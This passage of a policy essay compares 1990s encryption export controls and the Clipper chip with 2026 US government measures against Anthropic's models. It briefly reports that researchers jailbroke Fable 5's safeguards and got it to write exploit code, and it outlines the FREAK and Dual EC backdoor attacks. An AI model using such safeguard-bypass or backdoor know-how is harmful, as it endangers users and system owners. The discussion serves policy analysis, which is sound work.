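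Diffie and Landau opposed the policy but agree that it worked in this sense for a long time, both in the United States and abroad. They give three reasons. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it had to build products it could export. Security works best when engineers design it in from the start, so adding it abroad was awkward. A company that sold two versions had to pay for both and tell its foreign customers that they were getting the worse one, and few customers at home cared enough about security to justify the second version.

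This evidence is strong because it comes from opponents of the controls, who would have preferred to call them futile. Software also kept supporting the short keys after the rules that produced them ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites, including the NSA's own, still accepted export-strength keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

The export controls kept strong encryption from ordinary users until the late 1990s, but never from determined ones. The resulting weak defaults exposed Americans' purchases and business records to anyone with a few hundred dollars to spend on breaking them. The people police most wanted to overhear also had the most reason to seek out stronger encryption.

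The agencies then lost the advantage they had relied on, because the internet made millions of people want encryption and open-source software spread. Diffie and Landau explain that officials could pressure a company that made a packaged product, but could do much less about a program written by loosely connected volunteers in many countries, because foreigners could add strong encryption to it themselves. A free Australian version of Netscape's protocol already existed by 1995.

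The agencies were also becoming less united. Officials had justified the controls in public by talking about terrorists and drug dealers, and their proposals drifted toward what police wanted: a way to read one suspect's messages under a court order. That was of little use to the intelligence agencies, which sift foreign traffic in bulk. Diffie and Landau think this is why those agencies supported the later proposals less loudly. The split also helps explain why the Pentagon gave way in 1999.

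### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of vetted organizations to help them defend against hackers.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he wrote that until further notice the company must apply for a license before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

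Commerce's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), calls this an "is-informed" letter. It tells one company that it now needs a license, and it takes effect immediately without public notice. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). In the 1990s the departments of State, Defense, Energy and Justice could all appeal an encryption license they opposed, whereas Lutnick could act on his own signature.

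Officials and the company disagree about what prompted him. According to press reports that Forecast International collected, Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned officials. Politico reported that the NSA verified the flaw and that Treasury Secretary Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told Anthropic by phone. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group with links to China had gained access. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the flaw could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Kessler denied that a phone call was the basis and said the government had evaluated the risk itself. When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

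Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that testers had found only a few minor, already known flaws by asking the model to read some code and fix it. After two weeks of review, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the testers had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Eight other models could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

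Anthropic had reason to minimize the problem, and it chose which tests to describe. But anyone with the Amazon report could repeat those tests on public models, so lying about them would have been foolish. If the result is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not protect anyone from this technique. Officials could still reasonably worry that someone would extend the method to something worse, since Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities.

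The order also hurt people it was presumably meant to help. Two anonymous sources told Defense One that some NSA analysts had learned they would lose Mythos 5 (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*), though the agency may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements. The order did not bar NSA staff, who must be American citizens, but they lost the model because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality and turned it off for everyone. If Politico was right about who verified the flaw, the NSA helped bring about an order that led to the loss of one of its tools.

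### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets BIS require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

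Neither fits well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including a Canadian working for Anthropic in San Francisco. An export also normally requires something to leave the country, but when a user abroad sends a question and gets an answer, the model stays on a server. BIS wrote in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

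The Commerce Department's best reply is that enough access to a model could amount to a slow transfer of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rules on releasing software to foreigners inside the United States cover source code but not object code, the compiled form, even though an engineer can, with effort, partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing compiled software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

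Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing a controlled item, so instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology even if the model doesn't. But Lutnick's letter named the two models, not a category of answers. His authority was stronger over the few foreign employees at Anthropic who handle the model's parameters than over the millions of customers who never see them.

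No judge ruled on the AI export controls. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Bernstein's encryption case had ended similarly, with the government issuing new rules before the final ruling.

### What Commerce got for lifting the order

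On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that his letter listed Anthropic's promises to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

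The company said it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It promised officials early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a large amount of computing power for government research.

None of those terms concerns nationality. Lutnick had used a rule about foreigners to get a safer product and a closer look at the next one. The 1996 key-recovery offer worked similarly, but companies could refuse it and keep selling 40-bit products. Anthropic had lost both new models, and Lutnick mostly wanted testing that the company had already said it favored.

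One case weakly supports the first prediction, that no order cutting off foreign users in general will last six months. Lutnick ended this order because he got what he asked for, and a company that refused might stay under one much longer. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not share their models voluntarily. OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and no letter was made public.

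### What makes a control hold

Officials can control a technology most easily when somebody they can reach still has to do something for each use of it.

| What officials control | Can they take it back? | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Published code, such as PGP | No | Copy it |
| Packaged software, such as Netscape's browser | No, but they can influence the next version | Add a foreign program, or buy a foreign product |
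| A hosted AI model, such as Fable 5 | Yes, within hours | Use a rival's model, or distill this one |
| An open-weight AI model | No | Copy it |
| Advanced AI chips | No, but buyers need more of them | Smuggle them, or rent them abroad |

By this standard, a hosted model is easier to control than anything else in either dispute. Yet officials kept the 40-bit limit for about six years, and the June order lasted 18 days. The browser limit caused little trouble for anyone who did not think about security, because Netscape could still sell its product and its users rarely noticed the difference. Shutting off Fable 5 immediately disrupted customers who relied on it, and controls that cause such disruption draw opposition quickly.

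Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, and Opus 4.8 was a reasonable substitute for many tasks. An official who wanted a lasting control would similarly let foreigners use an older model, or one with tighter filters, and reserve the best one for vetted Americans. This would also let the NSA keep its tools. The list of approved organizations on 26 June was a step in this direction, because checking a list of companies is much easier than checking the nationality of every user.

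The effectiveness of such a control would still depend on what people could get elsewhere, which for AI increasingly means China. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that around the week of the order, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, whose parameters anyone can download. The article acknowledges that this does not prove the Chinese models matched Mythos. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are still Chinese and still some months behind the strongest public American models, and further behind those that American companies keep private.

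That gap limits how long a control on a hosted model can keep foreigners from getting similar abilities. Suppose it is six months. Foreigners who cannot use a new American model could then download a comparable one six months later, so the control would delay them by at most that long. The June order lasted about a tenth of that time. A permanent license rule would keep foreigners at most six months behind, and American companies would lose foreign customers for as long as it was in force. This may be worthwhile for a model that can break into power grids, if defenders use the delay to fix the flaws, but it is a poor trade for a model that helps with spreadsheets.

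The gap also varies by task. Kimi K2.7 may be far behind Mythos at planning a complicated attack, but according to Anthropic's evidence, it could already write the one demonstration behind the June order. Officials deciding whether a control is worthwhile need to compare models on the specific danger they fear. In 1996 Clinton exempted encryption from the rule requiring officials to consider foreign products, and Lutnick's letter contained no such comparison.

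Chips are different because training a leading model such as Mythos takes thousands of them and few companies can make them. Encryption didn't depend on scarce hardware, and a graduate student with a textbook could write a good cipher. The United States restricted the sale of chips to China in October 2022, as Forecast International recounts, under an approach the Biden administration called a small yard with a high fence. Chip controls can therefore slow the next Chinese model and keep the gap with U.S. models from closing. They can do very little about a model whose parameters are already on the internet, except limit how many copies a buyer can run at once.

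Export controls also depend on allied governments, because their companies can sell or rent out what American companies may not. The encryption controls eventually lost that support. In 1998 the Clinton administration persuaded 32 other countries to accept a common 64-bit limit for mass-market products. Then reports about Echelon, an American and British eavesdropping network that monitored commercial satellite traffic, convinced many Europeans that they needed protection from the United States. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would drop its own encryption controls within Europe and for close trading partners. In July, six months after issuing rules that were supposed to settle the matter, the administration removed its license requirement for the same countries.

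Lutnick's order placed the same restrictions on those allies as on China. By then Anthropic had opened its Mythos program to about 150 organizations, many of them running critical infrastructure, in more than 15 countries. The foreign organizations were still waiting for Mythos 5 on the day Lutnick lifted the controls.

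## Government purchasing and whether companies stood together

Besides using license rules to limit what companies may sell to others, the government can influence the market through its own purchases. In 1993, officials hoped that a fairly small order would lead Americans to choose telephones that the police could listen in on.

### An order for 9,000 phones

The Clinton administration tried to influence the encryption market, as officials told the National Research Council's committee more than once, but it never asked Congress to outlaw encryption without key escrow. It planned for federal agencies to buy Clipper devices for their own calls and for calls with outsiders. Those orders would increase production and lower the cost of each device, and the lower prices would attract private buyers. People who had bought the devices to talk to the government would probably use them to talk to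 each other too.

The plan had a precedent in the Data Encryption Standard, which began as a standard for federal computers and spread around the world. But when the government wrote a standard for its computer networks, called GOSIP, and hoped that vendors would build to it, buyers and vendors adopted the internet's protocols instead.

Matt Blaze, who worked for AT&T at the time, writes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that the order was the company's reward for cooperating. AT&T quickly recalled the devices it had made with an ordinary cipher. Sessions (1993) put the price at about $1,000 a device, half what the FBI was paying for its existing secure phones.

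Few private customers bought Clipper devices. *Clipper Costing / NSA ATM Crypto Venture* (NetSurfer, 1994), a reader's repost of a mid-1994 Infosecurity News article, reported that the government had bought 9,000 and commercial customers a little over 1,000. AT&T had estimated the market at 250,000. According to the National Research Council, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 units by early 1996 across a product line that included versions without the Clipper chip. Even if the government bought no more after 1994, private customers bought at most about 6,000 devices in more than two years.

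The price put many people off. *Response to NAS Crypto Questions* (Shostack, 1994) gave it as $1,300 per device, and a call required two. *Big Brother Calling*, a Wired review, admired the engineering but pointed out the same problem. The device's usefulness depended on how many other people owned one, and federal agencies added few users. They were free to choose other equipment, and Blaze says most of the units they did buy sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

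People willing to pay a high price for privacy had good reason to avoid Clipper phones, because the government held the keys, and AT&T sold versions with its own ciphers and no key escrow. Raymond Kammer of NIST hoped that citizens would buy Clipper phones to talk to government agencies, but few citizens needed encrypted calls with agencies.

Steve Walker, who ran the security company Trusted Information Systems, estimated that police tapped about 5,000 of the country's 500 million phones a year, or 0.001%. At that rate, the 250,000 Clipper devices AT&T hoped to sell would produce two or three taps a year. Running the two offices that held the keys would cost about $6 million a year, or about $2.4 million per tap. Walker assumed that police would tap Clipper owners no more often than anyone else. The real rate might be higher, though drug dealers who had read about the chip would be unlikely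 to buy a device that used it.

The Pentagon had more influence on software companies, with an order 83 times the size of the FBI's. It asked for 750,000 Fortezza cards, which plugged into a computer and used the same cipher and key escrow as Clipper. One vendor offered them for $69 each, and Netscape and Oracle announced that their products would support them. The National Research Council thought it was too early to say whether private customers would want the cards.

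### Separate deals and a common lobby

Companies were nearly unanimous at first. In May 1993 a coalition chaired by the Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote to President Clinton questioning the Clipper plan. The signers listed in EFF (1993) included IBM, Apple, Microsoft, Lotus, Sun, Hewlett-Packard, RSA Data Security and even AT&T, which was about to sell a Clipper device. A week later the coalition sent more than 100 questions, including who would pay to replace a device once its escrowed keys had been used.

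RSA, which licensed encryption to much of the industry, campaigned hardest against Clipper. It distributed a poster urging people to sink the chip, and after Vice President Gore softened the policy in July 1994, it joked in RSA Data Security's *Ciphertext* (1994) about printing a revised edition. The newsletter also relayed a complaint from corporations that needed to communicate securely with federal agencies and feared that the agencies' purchases would force them to use escrow. Officials had planned roughly that. The same issue lists AT&T's Model 3600, the phone device that came with a Clipper chip, among the products licensed to use RSA's technology.

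Lotus broke ranks in January 1996. Its Notes program, which companies used for e-mail and shared documents, had 64-bit keys in the United States and much weaker ones abroad. Lotus, by then part of IBM, got permission to export 64-bit keys by giving the government a head start on them. Kaufman (1996), in *Differential Workfactor Cryptography*, explains how it worked:

1. The program chose a random 64-bit key for each message.
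2. It encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key that the U.S. government had supplied, and attached the result to the message.
3. The receiving program recalculated the attachment and refused to open the message if it was missing or wrong.

The government could decrypt the 24 bits with its private key and had to search for only the other 40, which would take about 10 hours on the $200 chip that Blaze and his colleagues had described that month. An attacker without that key would have to search all 64 bits, which would take the same chip about 19,500 years.

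Lotus did not say which agency had supplied the key, though the NSA is the obvious candidate. Clipper at least required two agencies to hand over their parts of a key, whereas the Lotus design did not require the government to ask anyone. Lotus said it still opposed the export rules. Ray Ozzie, who created Notes, told the Wall Street Journal that "we were desperate enough" to negotiate a short-term fix, according to IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996). Customers had been telling the company that it could no longer call Notes secure.

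IBM went further that fall. On 1 October the administration said it might lift all export limits for companies that let police recover keys. Markoff (1996) reported in *Compromise Is Offered on Computer Security Codes* that an alliance led by IBM had recommended the approach and that the CIA approved of it. The next day eleven members introduced the alliance in Business Wire's *High-Tech Leaders Join Forces to Enable International Strong Encryption* (1996). Seven of them, including RSA, had signed the 1993 letter against Clipper. RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, now said that "Export controls are a fact of life". Another 29 had joined by mid-December, according to Young (1996) in *KRA_gak*.

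This was less of a reversal than it looks. A business needs to read an employee's files after the employee quits or forgets a password, so some companies were already selling key recovery for their customers' own use. Walker's company sold such a system, and RSA sold one that could split a master key among up to 255 trustees. These companies had objected to Clipper partly because the government held the keys. The alliance's version left the keys with the customer, who could then obey a court order.

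Individual companies also accepted the administration's offer of two years of 56-bit exports in return for a plan to build key recovery. In a February 1998 speech reproduced in *BXA, UK Ban, McCain-Kerrey* (Young, 1998), William Reinsch of the Commerce Department said it had approved 47 plans and had five more pending. More companies accepted than the offer's bad reputation suggests. But a plan was only a promise, and when Commerce had approved 32 of them, it had cleared just three key recovery products for the easier export terms. The department eliminated the plans at the end of 1998, as the Bureau of Export Administration's rule shows. Most of these companies probably got two years of better export terms for little in return, although they also gave Commerce officials a statistic to cite as evidence that the policy was working.

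Meanwhile the companies were lobbying to abolish the same policy. Americans for Computer Privacy started in March 1998, and by October it said it had more than 100 companies and 40 associations, from banks to manufacturers (Americans for Computer Privacy, 1998). That July it ran television commercials, which Lott (1998) praised on the Senate floor in *Media Campaign Helps Inform Congressional Action on Encryption*. Civil liberties groups also supported the effort, and EFF (1998) welcomed the added business presence. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a founding member, warned that the United States would be "exporting jobs rather than encryption technology" (CCIA, 1998).

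The companies kept lobbying together despite their separate deals because one company's export license did not prevent another from getting one. When Lotus got better terms, Netscape could ask for the same, and both still preferred a law that removed the need to ask. With Pentagon contracts, by contrast, a supplier that refuses a term can lose its business to rivals that accept it.

### The suppliers who took Anthropic's place

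On the evening of 26 February, a day before the Pentagon's deadline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company shared Anthropic's two limits. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse as well. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in.

Late the next evening, a few hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, Altman announced that OpenAI would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The contract language OpenAI published allowed use for all lawful purposes. It barred the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, and it tied the handling of private information to the Fourth Amendment and other existing law. OpenAI also kept some practical safeguards, under which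 its models would run only in the cloud with the company's own filters and its security-cleared staff would be involved.

So OpenAI had a clause on each of Anthropic's two subjects, but critics quickly noticed that both clauses largely deferred to the law. Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons outright, and agencies can legally buy a great deal of data about Americans from commercial brokers.

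Within days Altman had renegotiated. Under the new wording, the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it had bought. Altman added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a further contract change before they could use the service. The fourth prediction is that no known Pentagon contract will let a supplier forbid a lawful use, and this one comes close, because buying data is often lawful. The words "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" leave the Pentagon's lawyers some room to argue that a particular use is allowed. Still, OpenAI got a fair part of what Anthropic had wanted on surveillance, even though Hegseth had said that no supplier would have a veto.

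OpenAI could bargain partly because the Pentagon had just lost Anthropic and needed a replacement, and a second refusal would have embarrassed the Pentagon. Altman also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

Based on public information, other suppliers asked for less. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to all lawful use on classified networks before the deadline. By early May the Pentagon had announced classified agreements with several more companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The Information reported that, under Google's contract, its AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations. If that is accurate, Google stated a preference that it cannot enforce.

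### Who supported Anthropic in court

The same industry that supplied replacements also objected to how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. On the day Anthropic sued, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacity. They argued that if the Pentagon was dissatisfied, it could have canceled the contract and bought from another company. Microsoft, a large military supplier, filed its own brief a day later.

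In April four trade associations supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit with TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). One of them, CCIA, had helped start Americans for Computer Privacy 28 years earlier. The associations' case rested on how the government buys commercial products, not on whether Anthropic's two limits were wise. Since 1994 Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, usually on ordinary commercial terms. The associations argued that companies will reconsider whether to sell to the government at all if an agency can respond to a term it dislikes by declaring the seller a security risk.

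They also complained that the exclusion would be hard to follow in practice. A contractor can stop selling Claude to the Pentagon easily enough, but many contractors use it to write and test their own software. Once Claude's code is in a product, nobody can cleanly remove it, and the contractor may not know which lines Claude wrote. The exclusion covers anything a contractor uses in performing a Pentagon contract, so a company would have to review how it does all of its work.

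The government replied that it had only barred Anthropic's software from work on government contracts. That rule is narrower than Hegseth's original ban on any commercial dealings with the company, which Judge Lin later set aside. The associations had reason to exaggerate the cost of complying, but their account of how widely companies use Claude is believable.

Companies and their employees were therefore fairly united about the designation but not at all about the two limits. Nobody had to give up a sale to file a brief, but Google's and OpenAI's managers would have had to give one up to support Anthropic in February, and they signed contracts instead.

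### Amazon and the June order

The most awkward relationship is with Amazon, which had invested roughly $13 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic had in turn committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to Miami Herald (2026). Some accounts say Amazon caused the export order of 12 June. Herrera and Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that one of Anthropic's top investors had "sparked" it, and Axios made a similar claim in the title *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

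The evidence is weaker than that. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Arab News, cites a single unnamed person who said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was "among tech leaders" who raised concerns with senior officials, which implies that others did too. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, lists Jassy's warning as one of several reported causes. The Miami Herald, citing the Wall Street Journal and TechCrunch, describes a call in which Jassy told Treasury Secretary Bessent and other officials what Amazon's researchers had extracted from Fable 5. Commerce's export chief denied that a call was the basis for the order.

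Amazon's researchers very probably found the flaw, and Jassy probably told the government about it. This doesn't show that he asked for or expected export controls. He had little obvious reason to want them, because an order that shut down Anthropic's best products would hurt Amazon's investment in the company. Amazon's own AI models compete with Anthropic's, so a competitive motive is possible, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

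### An ordinary buyer's rights

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that it behaved like any other customer. An airline can reject a manufacturer that won't build seats of the width it wants, and nobody would call that punishment. A military buyer has more reason to be strict, because soldiers' lives may depend on whether the product does what they ask. Congress prefers commercial terms but allows agencies to depart from them when the terms don't meet the government's needs. Large private buyers also tell their suppliers which parts to use, so extending the exclusion to contractors' work for the Pentagon is not unusual in itself.

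Anthropic's supporters mostly accept that the government can buy from other companies. The Google and OpenAI employees argued that, because it can, it did not need the designation. An ordinary customer doesn't declare a supplier a danger to national security in order to stop buying from it. Nor does it try to stop the supplier's other customers from dealing with it, as Hegseth did in his February post.

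Officials had a similar aim for the Clipper order. The FBI was entitled to buy its agents any phones it liked, but officials also wanted the purchase to change which phones everyone else used, by making Clipper cheaper and more common. Private buyers could ignore that effort, while a military contractor in early March 2026 would have taken a risk by ignoring Hegseth.

### Whether substitutes gave the Pentagon leverage

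A buyer with several willing suppliers should have leverage over one that resists its demands, but how much depends on how close the substitutes are for each task. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic in nearly all its classified work. Replacement was slower in contractors' software, where Claude was embedded, and the NSA still wanted Mythos.

Anthropic still holds to both limits despite the Pentagon's pressure. That pressure may have had more effect on other companies, because any supplier considering a similar refusal has now seen what can follow. This effect is hard to measure, and the amended OpenAI contract shows that a supplier can still gain something through quiet negotiation.

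In 1993, by contrast, the government won over AT&T, the one supplier it needed, with an order for 9,000 devices, but then could not win over AT&T's customers.

### Whether other customers made the loss bearable

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most about $100 million a year. In February 2026 the company said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. Losing the whole contract would have cost it about 0.7% of that. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion that month and at more than twice as much by June, so they evidently did not think the loss was serious.

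The direct loss doesn't count customers who might follow the Pentagon in leaving. Some contractors and agencies did cut ties, though Lin's injunction probably kept others from doing so. Investors also knew by June that the White House was talking to the company again. The market made the loss of one customer bearable, but nobody has tested whether Anthropic could withstand Hegseth's full threat, which might have cut it off from Amazon's computers.

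The encryption companies' experience supports the same distinction. They could easily do without government orders for Clipper products, and most did. Lotus gave the government 24 bits of every exported key because it needed its foreign customers and the government controlled access to them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly had the same kind of control over Anthropic and used it to win concessions. Once the courts had narrowed the ban, the Pentagon controlled only its own budget, and it got none of what it wanted.

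## Which encryption policies lasted, and which AI measures resemble them

Most of the encryption policies that lasted are administrative. The Commerce Department still classifies encrypted products and collects reports on some of them. A 1994 law still requires telephone companies to help with wiretaps, and NIST still writes the standards that civilian agencies and much of the world use. Officials lost key escrow and short keys, which they had wanted most. Comparing the policies that lasted with those that did not is a rough guide to which of the 2026 AI measures will last.

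### What exporters do now

Encryption with keys longer than 56 bits is still on the Commerce Control List, to which Clinton moved it in 1996. American companies can't send it to a few embargoed countries. For most other destinations, a seller's duties depend on the product:

| Product | Before export | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Software sold to the general public, such as a phone app | The seller classifies it | Usually nothing |
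| Ordinary business software | The seller classifies it | A spreadsheet once a year |
| Network equipment for phone companies, unpublished source code, products customized for governments | The seller asks Commerce to classify it, which usually means a 30-day wait | Sales reports twice a year |
| Published source code | Nothing, or one email if the cipher is non-standard | Nothing |

Commerce's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out most of these duties in its regulations. Exporters send the yearly spreadsheet by email, and the trade lawyers Braverman and Wong (2024) note in *Reminder* that it is due on 1 February. A cipher counts as non-standard if it is unpublished and no recognized standards body has approved it. Daniel Bernstein, who had to sue to post his program in the 1990s, would therefore have to send the government at most one email today.

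Commerce loosened the rules to this point in several steps. In October 2000, nine months after the main reform, it removed a 30-day wait for sales to the closest U.S. partners (Federal Register, 2000). In 2010 it stopped reviewing less sensitive products and instead asked companies to register and file the yearly report (Federal Register, 2010). It dropped the registration in 2016. Before March 2021, developers had to notify Commerce before posting source code, even if it used only standard ciphers (Sidley, *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update*, 2021), and companies that sent unfinished software abroad for testing had to email both Commerce and the NSA (Goodwin, *Spring Cleaning*, 2021). Commerce ended most of these notices that month.

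The NSA lost the power to block most encryption exports, but it still gets copies of the yearly reports, which contain information about what American companies sell.

The encryption rules lasted without a secure statute. The main export control law lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. The rules survived those 17 years because nobody with influence wanted them to end. Exporters found the filing duties tolerable, and officials had no better alternative.

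### The wiretap law

Brent Scowcroft's 1992 plan was to seek a law on telephone networks first and deal with encryption later. The first part succeeded when Clinton signed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in October 1994. The law requires phone companies to be able to isolate a customer's calls and deliver them, along with the numbers dialed, to police who have legal authority.

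Congress attached two relevant limits. Officials can't dictate how a company designs its network, and a company doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. For example, if two people talk through an app that encrypts the call on their phones, their phone company can comply with the law by giving police the encrypted data, even if police can't read it.

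Congress also authorized $500 million to reimburse companies for upgrading older equipment. Carriers still complained about the cost and fought the FBI for years over technical details. But in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect with ordinary phones. The D.C. Circuit upheld the extension in 2006. The exception for encryption is still in the law.

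### The contest that chose AES

NIST officially led work on civilian standards, but it had little real control while the NSA could stall its projects and the White House could impose Clipper on it. It gained that control through the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced the old 56-bit cipher.

In 1997 NIST invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher that could use 128-bit, 192-bit and 256-bit keys. Fifteen entries qualified. The designers had to publish their methods, and they spent the next two years trying to break one another's ciphers, at public conferences and in print. NIST cut the field to five in August 1999, picked the Belgian entry in October 2000 and issued it as a standard in November 2001. The NSA checked the finalists but had no vote on the result.

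In 2003 the NSA approved AES for classified information, up to top secret with the longer keys. Soldiers, banks and phone makers therefore rely on the same cipher, so the Pentagon would hurt itself by weakening it. NIST has since run similar contests, including ones for a hash function (a method of fingerprinting data), ciphers for very small devices, and methods that should resist quantum computers. It published the first three standards from the quantum contest in 2024.

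### What the short keys left behind

NIST did not withdraw Clipper's formal standard until 2015, two decades after it had stopped serving a purpose. The key-length limits ended in 2000 but did more lasting damage, because programmers had built the weak encryption options into software and nobody removed them all.

The export rules had also capped the public keys that a browser and a website use to agree on a session key, at 512 bits. An attacker doesn't try such keys one at a time. He factors a large number into its two secret prime factors, which is much easier, so 512 bits gives far less protection than the number suggests. In March 2015, researchers in France, Spain and the United States published an attack they called FREAK:

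1. A browser asks a website for an ordinary strong connection.
2. An attacker on the same network changes the request so that it asks for the old export-strength encryption.
3. The website still supports the old option, so it sends a 512-bit key.
4. The browser never asked for a weak key, but because of a bug it accepts this one.
5. The attacker factors the key and can then read or alter what passes between the two.

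Step 5 took about seven hours on rented computers and cost about $100. Many websites reused the same weak key until the server restarted, so an attacker had to pay only once. More than a third of the sites whose certificates browsers trusted would accept the request in step 2.

Two months later, a second team published Logjam, an attack that exploited a flaw in the web's encryption protocol and didn't need a browser bug. About 8% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable. Most of those used the same 512-bit prime number, so after a week of calculations on that number, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute.

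Some of the people at risk in 2015 were children when officials negotiated the 40-bit deal in 1992. This is a reason to care about what a government demand leaves inside a product, and it applies much more to a retrained Claude than to a deleted contract term.

### A suspected backdoor in a NIST standard

NIST's openness failed badly once. In 2006 it published a standard containing four ways to generate the random numbers that encryption needs for its keys. An attacker who can predict those numbers doesn't have to break the cipher. One of the four, Dual EC, came from the NSA and was much slower than the others.

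Dual EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Points on the curve can be added together, and adding a point to itself repeatedly multiplies it by a whole number. This is easy to calculate, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the multiplier from the result. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. In each round it calculates *sQ* and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate, then calculates *sP* and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next *s*.

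Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. An eavesdropper who knows *d* can take one output, which is missing 16 bits, and recover *sQ* by trying all 65,536 possible values of those bits. Multiplying by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which reveals the next secret number and therefore all the generator's later output.

Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. NIST kept Dual EC as an option anyway. In 2013 the New York Times reported, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST told people to stop using the generator and removed it from the standard. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew *d*, though few cryptographers doubt it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products,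 and RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that someone had secretly altered the code in its firewalls. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced the product's *Q*. Whoever held the *d* matching the new *Q* could then read the firewalls' private traffic. Opponents of Clipper had warned that somebody else would eventually use a backdoor built for the government, as apparently happened here.

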